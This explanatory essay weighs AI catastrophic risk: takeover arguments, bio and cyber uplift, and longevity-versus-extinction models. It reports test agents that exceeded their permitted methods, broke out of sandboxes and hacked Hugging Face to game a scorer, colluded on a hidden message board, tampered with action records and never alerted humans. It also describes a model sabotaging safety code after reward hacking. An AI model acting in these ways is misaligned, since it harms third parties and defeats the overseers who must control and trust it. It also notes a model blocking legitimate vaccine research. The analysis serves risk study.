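Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, the way people do now. Someone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks AI systems could gain advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, robots and drones, and new weapons. If progress continues as it has since 2018, he expects that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans and think much faster.

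One objection to the fear of losing control is that intelligence does not by itself give an AI system power. The system would still need data centres, electricity and people to maintain both, and intelligence alone would not free it from confinement. Governments could also use their own AI systems for defence.

The comparison with a prisoner holds only if people keep AI locked up, but companies and governments are giving it access to code, money and equipment because it is useful. An AI system could also pay or persuade people to do physical work for it. Switching off all AI systems would be very disruptive once hospitals and banks depended on them, and a country that did so alone would worry about rivals that had not. Defensive AI would help only if it did not cooperate with the attackers.

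This premise depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. A society with ten years to secure its computers and test its defences would be much harder to overpower than one that faced vastly superhuman systems after a year of sudden progress. Someone who doubts a rapid intelligence explosion should therefore be less confident of the premise, even if they accept that AI will eventually far exceed human ability.

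### Whether correction would come too late

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method would not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could kill everyone. Tests on weaker systems might not be enough, because a misaligned system that cannot yet overpower humans has a reason to behave well until it can. Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn".

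Christiano adds more ordinary reasons. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that companies' methods of assessing risk are probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong. He also said their security is too weak. If a company built a dangerous model and held it back, thieves might steal it or the techniques for making it, and the company would then be under pressure to continue.

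Critics can reply that progress is unlikely to jump from harmless systems to unstoppable ones, because incompetent attempts should come first and people would react to them. According to New Humanist, Bostrom himself has become more optimistic about superintelligence, partly because society now pays more attention to managing the risks.

Early warnings make the one-try argument less convincing, but people can notice a warning and still fail to correct the problem, as OpenAI did before its agents attacked another company in July 2026.

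### From loss of control to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. It might use the land, energy and materials that people need to live, or kill them because they could build a rival. Soares told Mounk that if anyone builds such a system, everyone will most likely die.

Christiano is less certain, but thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards, if the environment became uninhabitable. Even if everyone survived, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination.

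One reason to think some people might survive is that an AI with the resources of the solar system would give up very little by sparing Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky answered in 2024 that the small size of a sacrifice is not a reason to make it. He compared the AI to a billionaire, who does not give a stranger 77 dollars just because the sum is a similarly tiny part of his fortune.

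Whether a misaligned system would spare humanity depends largely on whether training left it with some concern for people, since even slight concern might be enough. Nobody knows whether training would do so, but the possibility is a reason to consider extinction less likely than loss of control.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolated test environments. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, according to the same account. OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

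Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and took no payment from the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

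The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked in the way the tasks require. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They soon found one, but expected an automated scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. They hoped to find information in Hugging Face's systems about how the scorer worked.

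The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the scorer worked, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining infrastructure or passwords for wider use | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
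| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program in their own task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The agents were also wrong about the scorer. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI was not checking how the agents got their answers, so they could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

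By the early hours of 12 July, the agents had reached several private databases and code repositories. Many then stopped running at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### What the agents' behaviour shows

The instructions told each agent to use only one permitted method and warned that it would fail if it used another. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond the permitted method, but continued anyway. One explained that its task was impossible and that its "peers" were doing the same. This is strong evidence for the second premise, because the agents understood what OpenAI wanted and pursued a passing score instead.

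The agents' ethical training had some effect. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it thought the message would probably be unwanted or manipulative, and the other agent seems to have obeyed. But Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely limited what agents did.

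The cooperation is perhaps more worrying. More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined it. Some deliberately ruined their own chances of passing in order to gather information for the group, including one that gave up a very large remaining budget of computing time. None tried to alert a human. This is bad news for plans to have AI systems supervise each other, although OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may explain much of the cooperation.

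None of this shows an intention to take over. When agents tampered with records of their actions, their stated aim was to fool the scorer, and according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". After Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to return.

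Christiano argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. He acknowledges two important differences, which are that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to seize full control. He thinks a much more capable system could do both while still pursuing only a high score, since people might discover the cheating and take the score away.

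thezvi accepts this reasoning in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* but lists several ways it could fail. The system might stop once it had its score or decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice in time. The incident cannot show which outcome is more likely, because the agents took only the first steps of Christiano's scenario and his prediction depends on the later ones.

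The investigation also had limits. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on a scope that left out two of the most important questions: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done anything worse. The intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after the period under review. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. They also did not closely check the motives listed in the table.

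The events before the attack support the premise about late correction. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, erased the messages and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that it missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded this was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

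In late July, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Common Dreams mentions further incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, some involving government institutions. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The number of cases suggests that what happened in July was not a fluke, but it does not necessarily mean the models were worse, because companies were also running far more agents and looking harder for misbehaviour. In October, Christiano told BetaKit that the harms so far had been "very small-scale".

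### Progress in correcting misalignment

Developers have rated the danger of their own systems much lower than Christiano's forecasts might suggest. In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of acting on its own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating. But Claude Opus 4 was much weaker than the models of 2026, and Anthropic had argued partly that the model lacked the ability to cause such harm, an argument that becomes less useful as models improve.

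Better evidence comes from attempts to correct specific failures. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, taught models to consult written rules against hidden misbehaviour before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules or withheld information fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

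An Anthropic study from the same year, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. The researchers gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. When they asked it to help with work on AI safety, it tried to sabotage their code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated. This is probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general.

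These results are evidence that misalignment can be corrected, but they do not show that the corrections will work on systems far more capable than their makers. Both studies also predate July's events. Christiano considers current fixes promising but partial. As Patel summarises his position, no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He told BetaKit that his own organisation, which is working on an alternative to today's methods, has a chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

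OpenAI's plans after the incident include stronger isolation, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and changes to training. OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the company had a tool that might have stopped the attack but did not use it in the tests. In that case, technical progress would do little good unless companies also apply it to their internal systems.

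### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject many of the assumptions behind these arguments. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes could do serious harm, because organisations have to learn how to use it and satisfy regulators.

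Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in "AI as Normal Technology", consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One well-known example is the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that the story assumes someone would give great power to a system that has never shown it can interpret instructions sensibly. A system that took commands so literally, they say, would fail at minor jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception by AI as an important engineering problem that developers can work on throughout a product's life.

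Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that safety should not depend entirely on giving AI the right goals. Companies can limit what each system can access, monitor it, and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other machinery and software. If these measures keep a misaligned system from doing much damage, the misalignment is a manageable fault. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of control to make up a growing share of human work.

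The July incident supports some of this. The agents caused trouble partly because OpenAI's ordinary security was poor, and Hugging Face eventually removed them by ordinary means. The incident is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI systems will earn access gradually, because the agents did their damage during testing, before OpenAI had released the main model. Slow adoption by hospitals or banks does not protect against what happens inside an AI company, which can use a new model the day it finishes training.

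The two sides also disagree about how capable AI can become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly exceed people with good tools at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion. If they are right, the fourth premise is false even if the other four are true. Otherwise, cut-offs and monitoring that work on today's systems might fail against systems that are better than their designers at finding weaknesses.

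### What would raise or lower the estimated risk

In September, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, according to Infobae. Two months later, he put it nearer 10% than 1%. Faster progress, especially in AI research itself, accounts for much of that change, so a clear slowdown should lower such estimates.

The most alarming new observation would be one of the elements missing in July, such as an agent hiding copies of itself so that people could not shut it down, or agents planning together against the staff supervising them. It would be worse if this happened in a released product with all its safeguards running, or if the agents stopped mentioning their plans in the reasoning that developers read. Repeated failures after a company claimed to have fixed the cause would also raise the risk.

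METR wants independent researchers to find out whether past misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned remedy would work, The Decoder reports. If the July behaviour came from rewarding agents for persistence on impossible tasks, changing those tasks might mostly fix it. The second premise would be much stronger if the behaviour appeared under many different training methods.

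A year without serious incidents would be reassuring, but less so if dangerous systems could hide their misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current methods produce dangerously misaligned systems. They put the probability of a year without serious incidents at 60% if the systems are safe and 20% if they are dangerous. After such a year, their estimate of the danger should fall from 10% to about 4%. But if dangerous systems would often hide their misalignment, so that the probability of such a year was 50% even with dangerous systems, the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

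Tests designed to expose hidden misbehaviour would therefore be more informative than waiting. Researchers could give agents an opportunity to join a forbidden plan, without any sign that it was a test, and count how many reported the plan to a human. If most agents in a later generation reported it, that would be good evidence of progress, especially if they were more capable than the July agents and their developers had not trained them on that exact situation.

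## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

AI could also help cause a catastrophe while doing what its user asks. Someone who wanted to start an epidemic or shut down a hospital's computers could use a capable model as an expert assistant, and this would require neither AGI nor misalignment. For such an attack to succeed, someone has to want to cause harm, AI has to supply skills they lack, they have to carry out the work, and defenders have to fail to stop them. Most research concerns whether AI can supply the missing skills.

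### What uplift means and how researchers measure it

Uplift is how much more likely someone is to succeed at a task with AI than with only the tools they already have, such as a search engine. If 5% of people can complete a task with the internet alone and 10% can with both the internet and AI, the uplift is twofold. A model can answer every question about viruses correctly and still provide no uplift if the user could have found the answers elsewhere or can't act on them.

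The cheapest tests compare a model's answers with those of experts. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions about fixing failed experiments in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In other studies, people write a plan for an attack, with or without AI, and specialists grade it. In the most realistic studies, people do harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills.

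Before grading attack plans, researchers have to decide who counts as a non-expert and how large an improvement matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set such rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Their study, led by Amazon employees, measured separately how much AI helped people write a new plan and how much it helped them improve an old one. Graders who did not know which people had used AI sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological attacks. Turning a good plan into a working weapon would still take much more work.

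### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The participants worked for eight weeks without a teacher on tasks that modelled how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence.

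The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Before the results were known, biologists and superforecasters predicted a large benefit from AI.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to complete the core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the easiest core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

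None of the differences in completion between the two groups was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have either reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. People with AI also got further through the work, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

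So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a very large uplift, but weak evidence that they provided none.

### Why the result does not settle the present risk

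Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them keep improving. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations, shows how much this could matter. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as getting a computer-based planning step right, but only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded in the laboratory, which is a success rate of 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted.

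Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% figure is an upper estimate of what better advice could achieve, because people who planned well may also have been better at laboratory work.

Computer-based work seems to benefit most from AI. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which, on eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers.

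Scientists disagree about how much a lack of practical skill protects against misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. The 2025 trial partly supports this, because more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without a teacher. But over 90% failed to complete the core tasks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or hide their work.

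Repeating the trial with current models would be much more informative than this argument, but nobody has published such a result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest human study, in which only 20 participants planned on paper. The study found no significant difference between Reflection's model and a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what the internet already provides, and 20 people are too few to rule out an important difference. Reflection says it has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

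Even a large uplift for novices might raise the total risk by a smaller factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, novices accounted for a quarter of the present risk and the rest, from skilled groups and laboratory accidents, stayed the same (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2).

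### Developers' biological thresholds

AI companies must decide how to release a model before conclusive trials can be done, so some set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much more damage. In 2026 Anthropic treated its most capable models as having reached CB-1 but judged that they had not reached CB-2.

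When Anthropic first strengthened its safeguards, for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. Anthropic could treat the threshold as reached on those grounds without having measured an uplift, so its decision is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result. In 2026 there was still no proof that such models were dangerous in this way, or that they were safe.

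This kind of caution can also hinder useful research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which shut out people working on vaccines. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, told the *New York Times* in September that today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to the Greek news site Enikos. He is more concerned about what specialised models trained directly on genetic data may do later.

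The known cases of suspicious use are ambiguous. Anthropic disclosed five in September 2026, including a request for help with a grant proposal to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company did not accuse the researchers of wanting to cause harm, since similar work can lead to vaccines. Anthropic blocked the request, but the researchers were using a service that automatically passed rejected requests to another AI model. One company's safeguards are therefore much less effective if its competitors have weaker ones.

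### What AI can do in cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so AI can carry one out itself instead of just advising a person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and asked models to attack it from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that a model had become the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

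Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of success, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, staff might notice the early failures and block the attacker's access, so this calculation applies best to badly monitored targets.

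In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached. Under the 2025 version of the framework, this roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The classification is the company's own judgement of what the unrestricted model could do, and does not show that criminals have these abilities.

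### Documented use by criminals and states

There is far more evidence of malicious use of AI in cyberattacks than in biology. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company called the first reported espionage campaign directed by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) measures how much AI helps attackers by how much it increases the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

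One group in that report, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it. In a separate case, criminals broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. However, it sees only the attacks that use its own models, and it published only the most notable of those.

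Google also reported in November that it had for the first time seen attackers fully automate both finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*. The same month, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned that a freely available AI tool lets people with little technical expertise attack many targets at once.

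The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists published reports of cyberattacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected. It has 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI did some of the attacking itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, up from 13 in 2025. Some of this rise may come from journalists and security firms paying more attention. Only about half of the listed cases have the strongest grade of evidence.

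Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But it found that none exploited a new weakness, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). This suggests that AI has so far mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The documented cases support the claim that AI helps attackers, but they are mostly espionage, theft and extortion, so they provide little evidence about attacks that could kill large numbers of people. OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face without being told to, are a separate problem, though the same defences would help against both them and human attackers who use AI.

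### Whether defence can keep up

The same abilities can help defenders design vaccines and find software flaws to repair. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to develop medicines and prevent misuse, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI* describes an American start-up that says its model can recognise engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

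Defence against a new disease is likely to lag because a vaccine faces the same delays as other new drugs, however quickly AI designs it. An attacker would not have to run clinical trials or persuade anyone to accept a treatment. Even the Covid vaccines took about nine months, while an outbreak whose cases doubled every week would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks.

Preventing an outbreak avoids this delay. The United States has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker from obtaining the DNA they need, however good their AI system is. These rules work less well if suppliers in other countries do not apply them, or if the attacker is a state with its own laboratories. RAND, quoted by Hindustan Times, warns that no single safeguard is enough.

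Software defenders are better placed. They can examine their own code before releasing it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. Google already sells a system that uses AI to find and fix flaws, and the NCSC wants defensive AI agents that would detect and contain attacks in real time, as Futurescot reports. Attackers' current AI tools are also easy to notice because they work quickly and leave many traces.

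A software update protects people only after they install it, but its release also reveals the flaw it fixes. Suppose a hospital installs updates 30 days after their release and attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit the flaw. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. Even if the hospital then halved its own delay to 15 days, it would be exposed for 14 days, four more than before AI was used.

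More repairs could make this worse for a while. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a surge of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. His colleague David Chismon thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems that lack the latest updates.

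Large technology companies can probably repair their products quickly, but small hospitals, water companies and local councils often depend on old equipment that they cannot easily switch off or replace. Sometimes the manufacturer no longer provides updates. Even a model that finds every flaw is of limited use to these organisations until someone pays for new equipment.

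## Weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction

Some people who take the danger of extinction seriously still want superintelligence soon, because they expect to die of old age without it. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts people who may be born later, so it treats extinction as far worse than eight billion deaths because extinction also prevents all later lives.

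The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each calculated how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting under various assumptions, but neither claims to know how large the risk is.

### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from what people pay to reduce their risk of dying. In US estimates, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six times average annual consumption per person ($40,000).

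In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of ending the world. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth in consumption

With a yearly risk of 1%, the left side is 6%, less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At 2%, it is 12%, more than the gain, so they should stop immediately.

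As people become richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them, so at some point they should stop using the AI even if the yearly risk of extinction is only 1%. When they should stop depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a risk of about 4%.

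The answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives the average American today a well-being of 6 units. Doubling consumption raises this to 6.5, and a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7, and few people would risk their lives for such a small improvement.

### Why longer life justifies much more

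Jones then considers a one-time risk of extinction, taken when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. "Halved mortality" means that AI reduces the death rate to 0.5%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
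|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, lower mortality matters far more than any amount of wealth. The ceiling on well-being does not limit the value of extra years of life, because each one adds a full year of well-being.

For γ = 2, the value of the future is 7/d − 1/(d + g), where g is the growth rate and d is mortality plus 1% for discounting the future. Without AI, d and g are both 2% and the value is 325. Growth of 10% raises the value to about 342, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. Halving mortality as well raises the value to about 458 and the cutoff to 29.0%. Jones does not report the cutoff for halved mortality without extra growth, but his formula gives about 26%, so nearly all the justification for the larger risk comes from longer life.

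That result depends on Jones's unrealistic assumption that the risk of death is the same at every age, which means that halving the risk doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Under the Gompertz law, halving the risk at every age adds only about eight years, or 10%. If AI lengthened life by 10% in Jones's model, from 100 years to 110, the cutoffs would fall to about 9% for γ = 2 and 6% for γ = 3, though these two figures are not Jones's own. His larger cutoffs are still a reasonable guide to the value of a doubled lifespan, but doubling lifespan would take much more than halving mortality.

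Jones later calculated in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. Spread over twenty years, that value could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually on making AI safer. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The argument works even for someone who cares only about people alive today. Its weakest point is that nobody knows how much risk a given amount of spending would remove.

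### Bostrom's surgery analogy

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient, but without it the disease probably will within months. Similarly, without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die.

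His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 if it succeeds and cures ageing. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when x is below 97%.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life:

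x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after. If success added only 20 years of the same quality, the threshold would be 33% (1 − 40/60). If all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

The 97% threshold assumes that a superintelligence will certainly cure ageing if it doesn't kill people. The table relaxes this assumption. Only the 97% and 33% thresholds are Bostrom's, and the others apply his rule to different outcomes.

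| What success brings | Average years left after success | Launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, for certain | 1,400 | 97% |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 176 | 77% |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise no change | 54 | 25% |
| 20 extra years | 60 | 33% |
| 8 extra years, as from halving the risk of death at every age | 48 | 17% |

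If 10,000 worlds accepted a 25% risk of killing everyone for a 1% chance of a cure, everyone would die in 2,500 of them, people would live for many centuries in 75, and lifespans would stay the same in the other 7,425. Life expectancy breaks even only because the lives in those 75 worlds are so long. Many people would reject this gamble, and doing so would not be a mathematical error.

Bostrom acknowledges that people do not value all years equally, and that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Some of his later models therefore give a year of life less weight the later it comes. At the 3% annual discount rate he often uses, the same method as before gives a threshold of about 44% for choosing between launching now and never launching. Even a thousand extra years then count for very little if they come more than a century from now.

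### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled. Bostrom models such a delay by assuming that safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence by a fixed proportion every year, while people die of other causes at a rate of 2.5% a year.

Waiting another year to launch is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than the share of people who would die that year but whom a launch would have saved. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year reduces it by about 5 percentage points. The loss is about 1.25% of people on average, because 2.5% die during the year and a launch would have had only a 50% chance of saving them. Waiting therefore remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 19%, when the gain and the loss are both about 2%.

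The risk at which to launch depends on how fast safety improves. The starting risk only affects how long it takes to get there. Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
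| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model recommends a short wait when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. It can also recommend a short wait when safety improves very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk so little, and the risk at launch can then be very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the model recommends launching after about nine years, with a 32% chance of killing everyone.

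The next table shows how valuing life differently changes the answer when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The figures come from Bostrom's formulas.

| What counts | Launch once risk is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all valued equally | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, and life after success twice as good | 25% | 6.7 years |
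| Discounted, and life after success infinitely good | 34% | 3.6 years |

Discounting the future favours waiting if a launch would only lengthen life, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that the launch might add. If the launch would also make life much better, discounting favours launching sooner. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately, because people would have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

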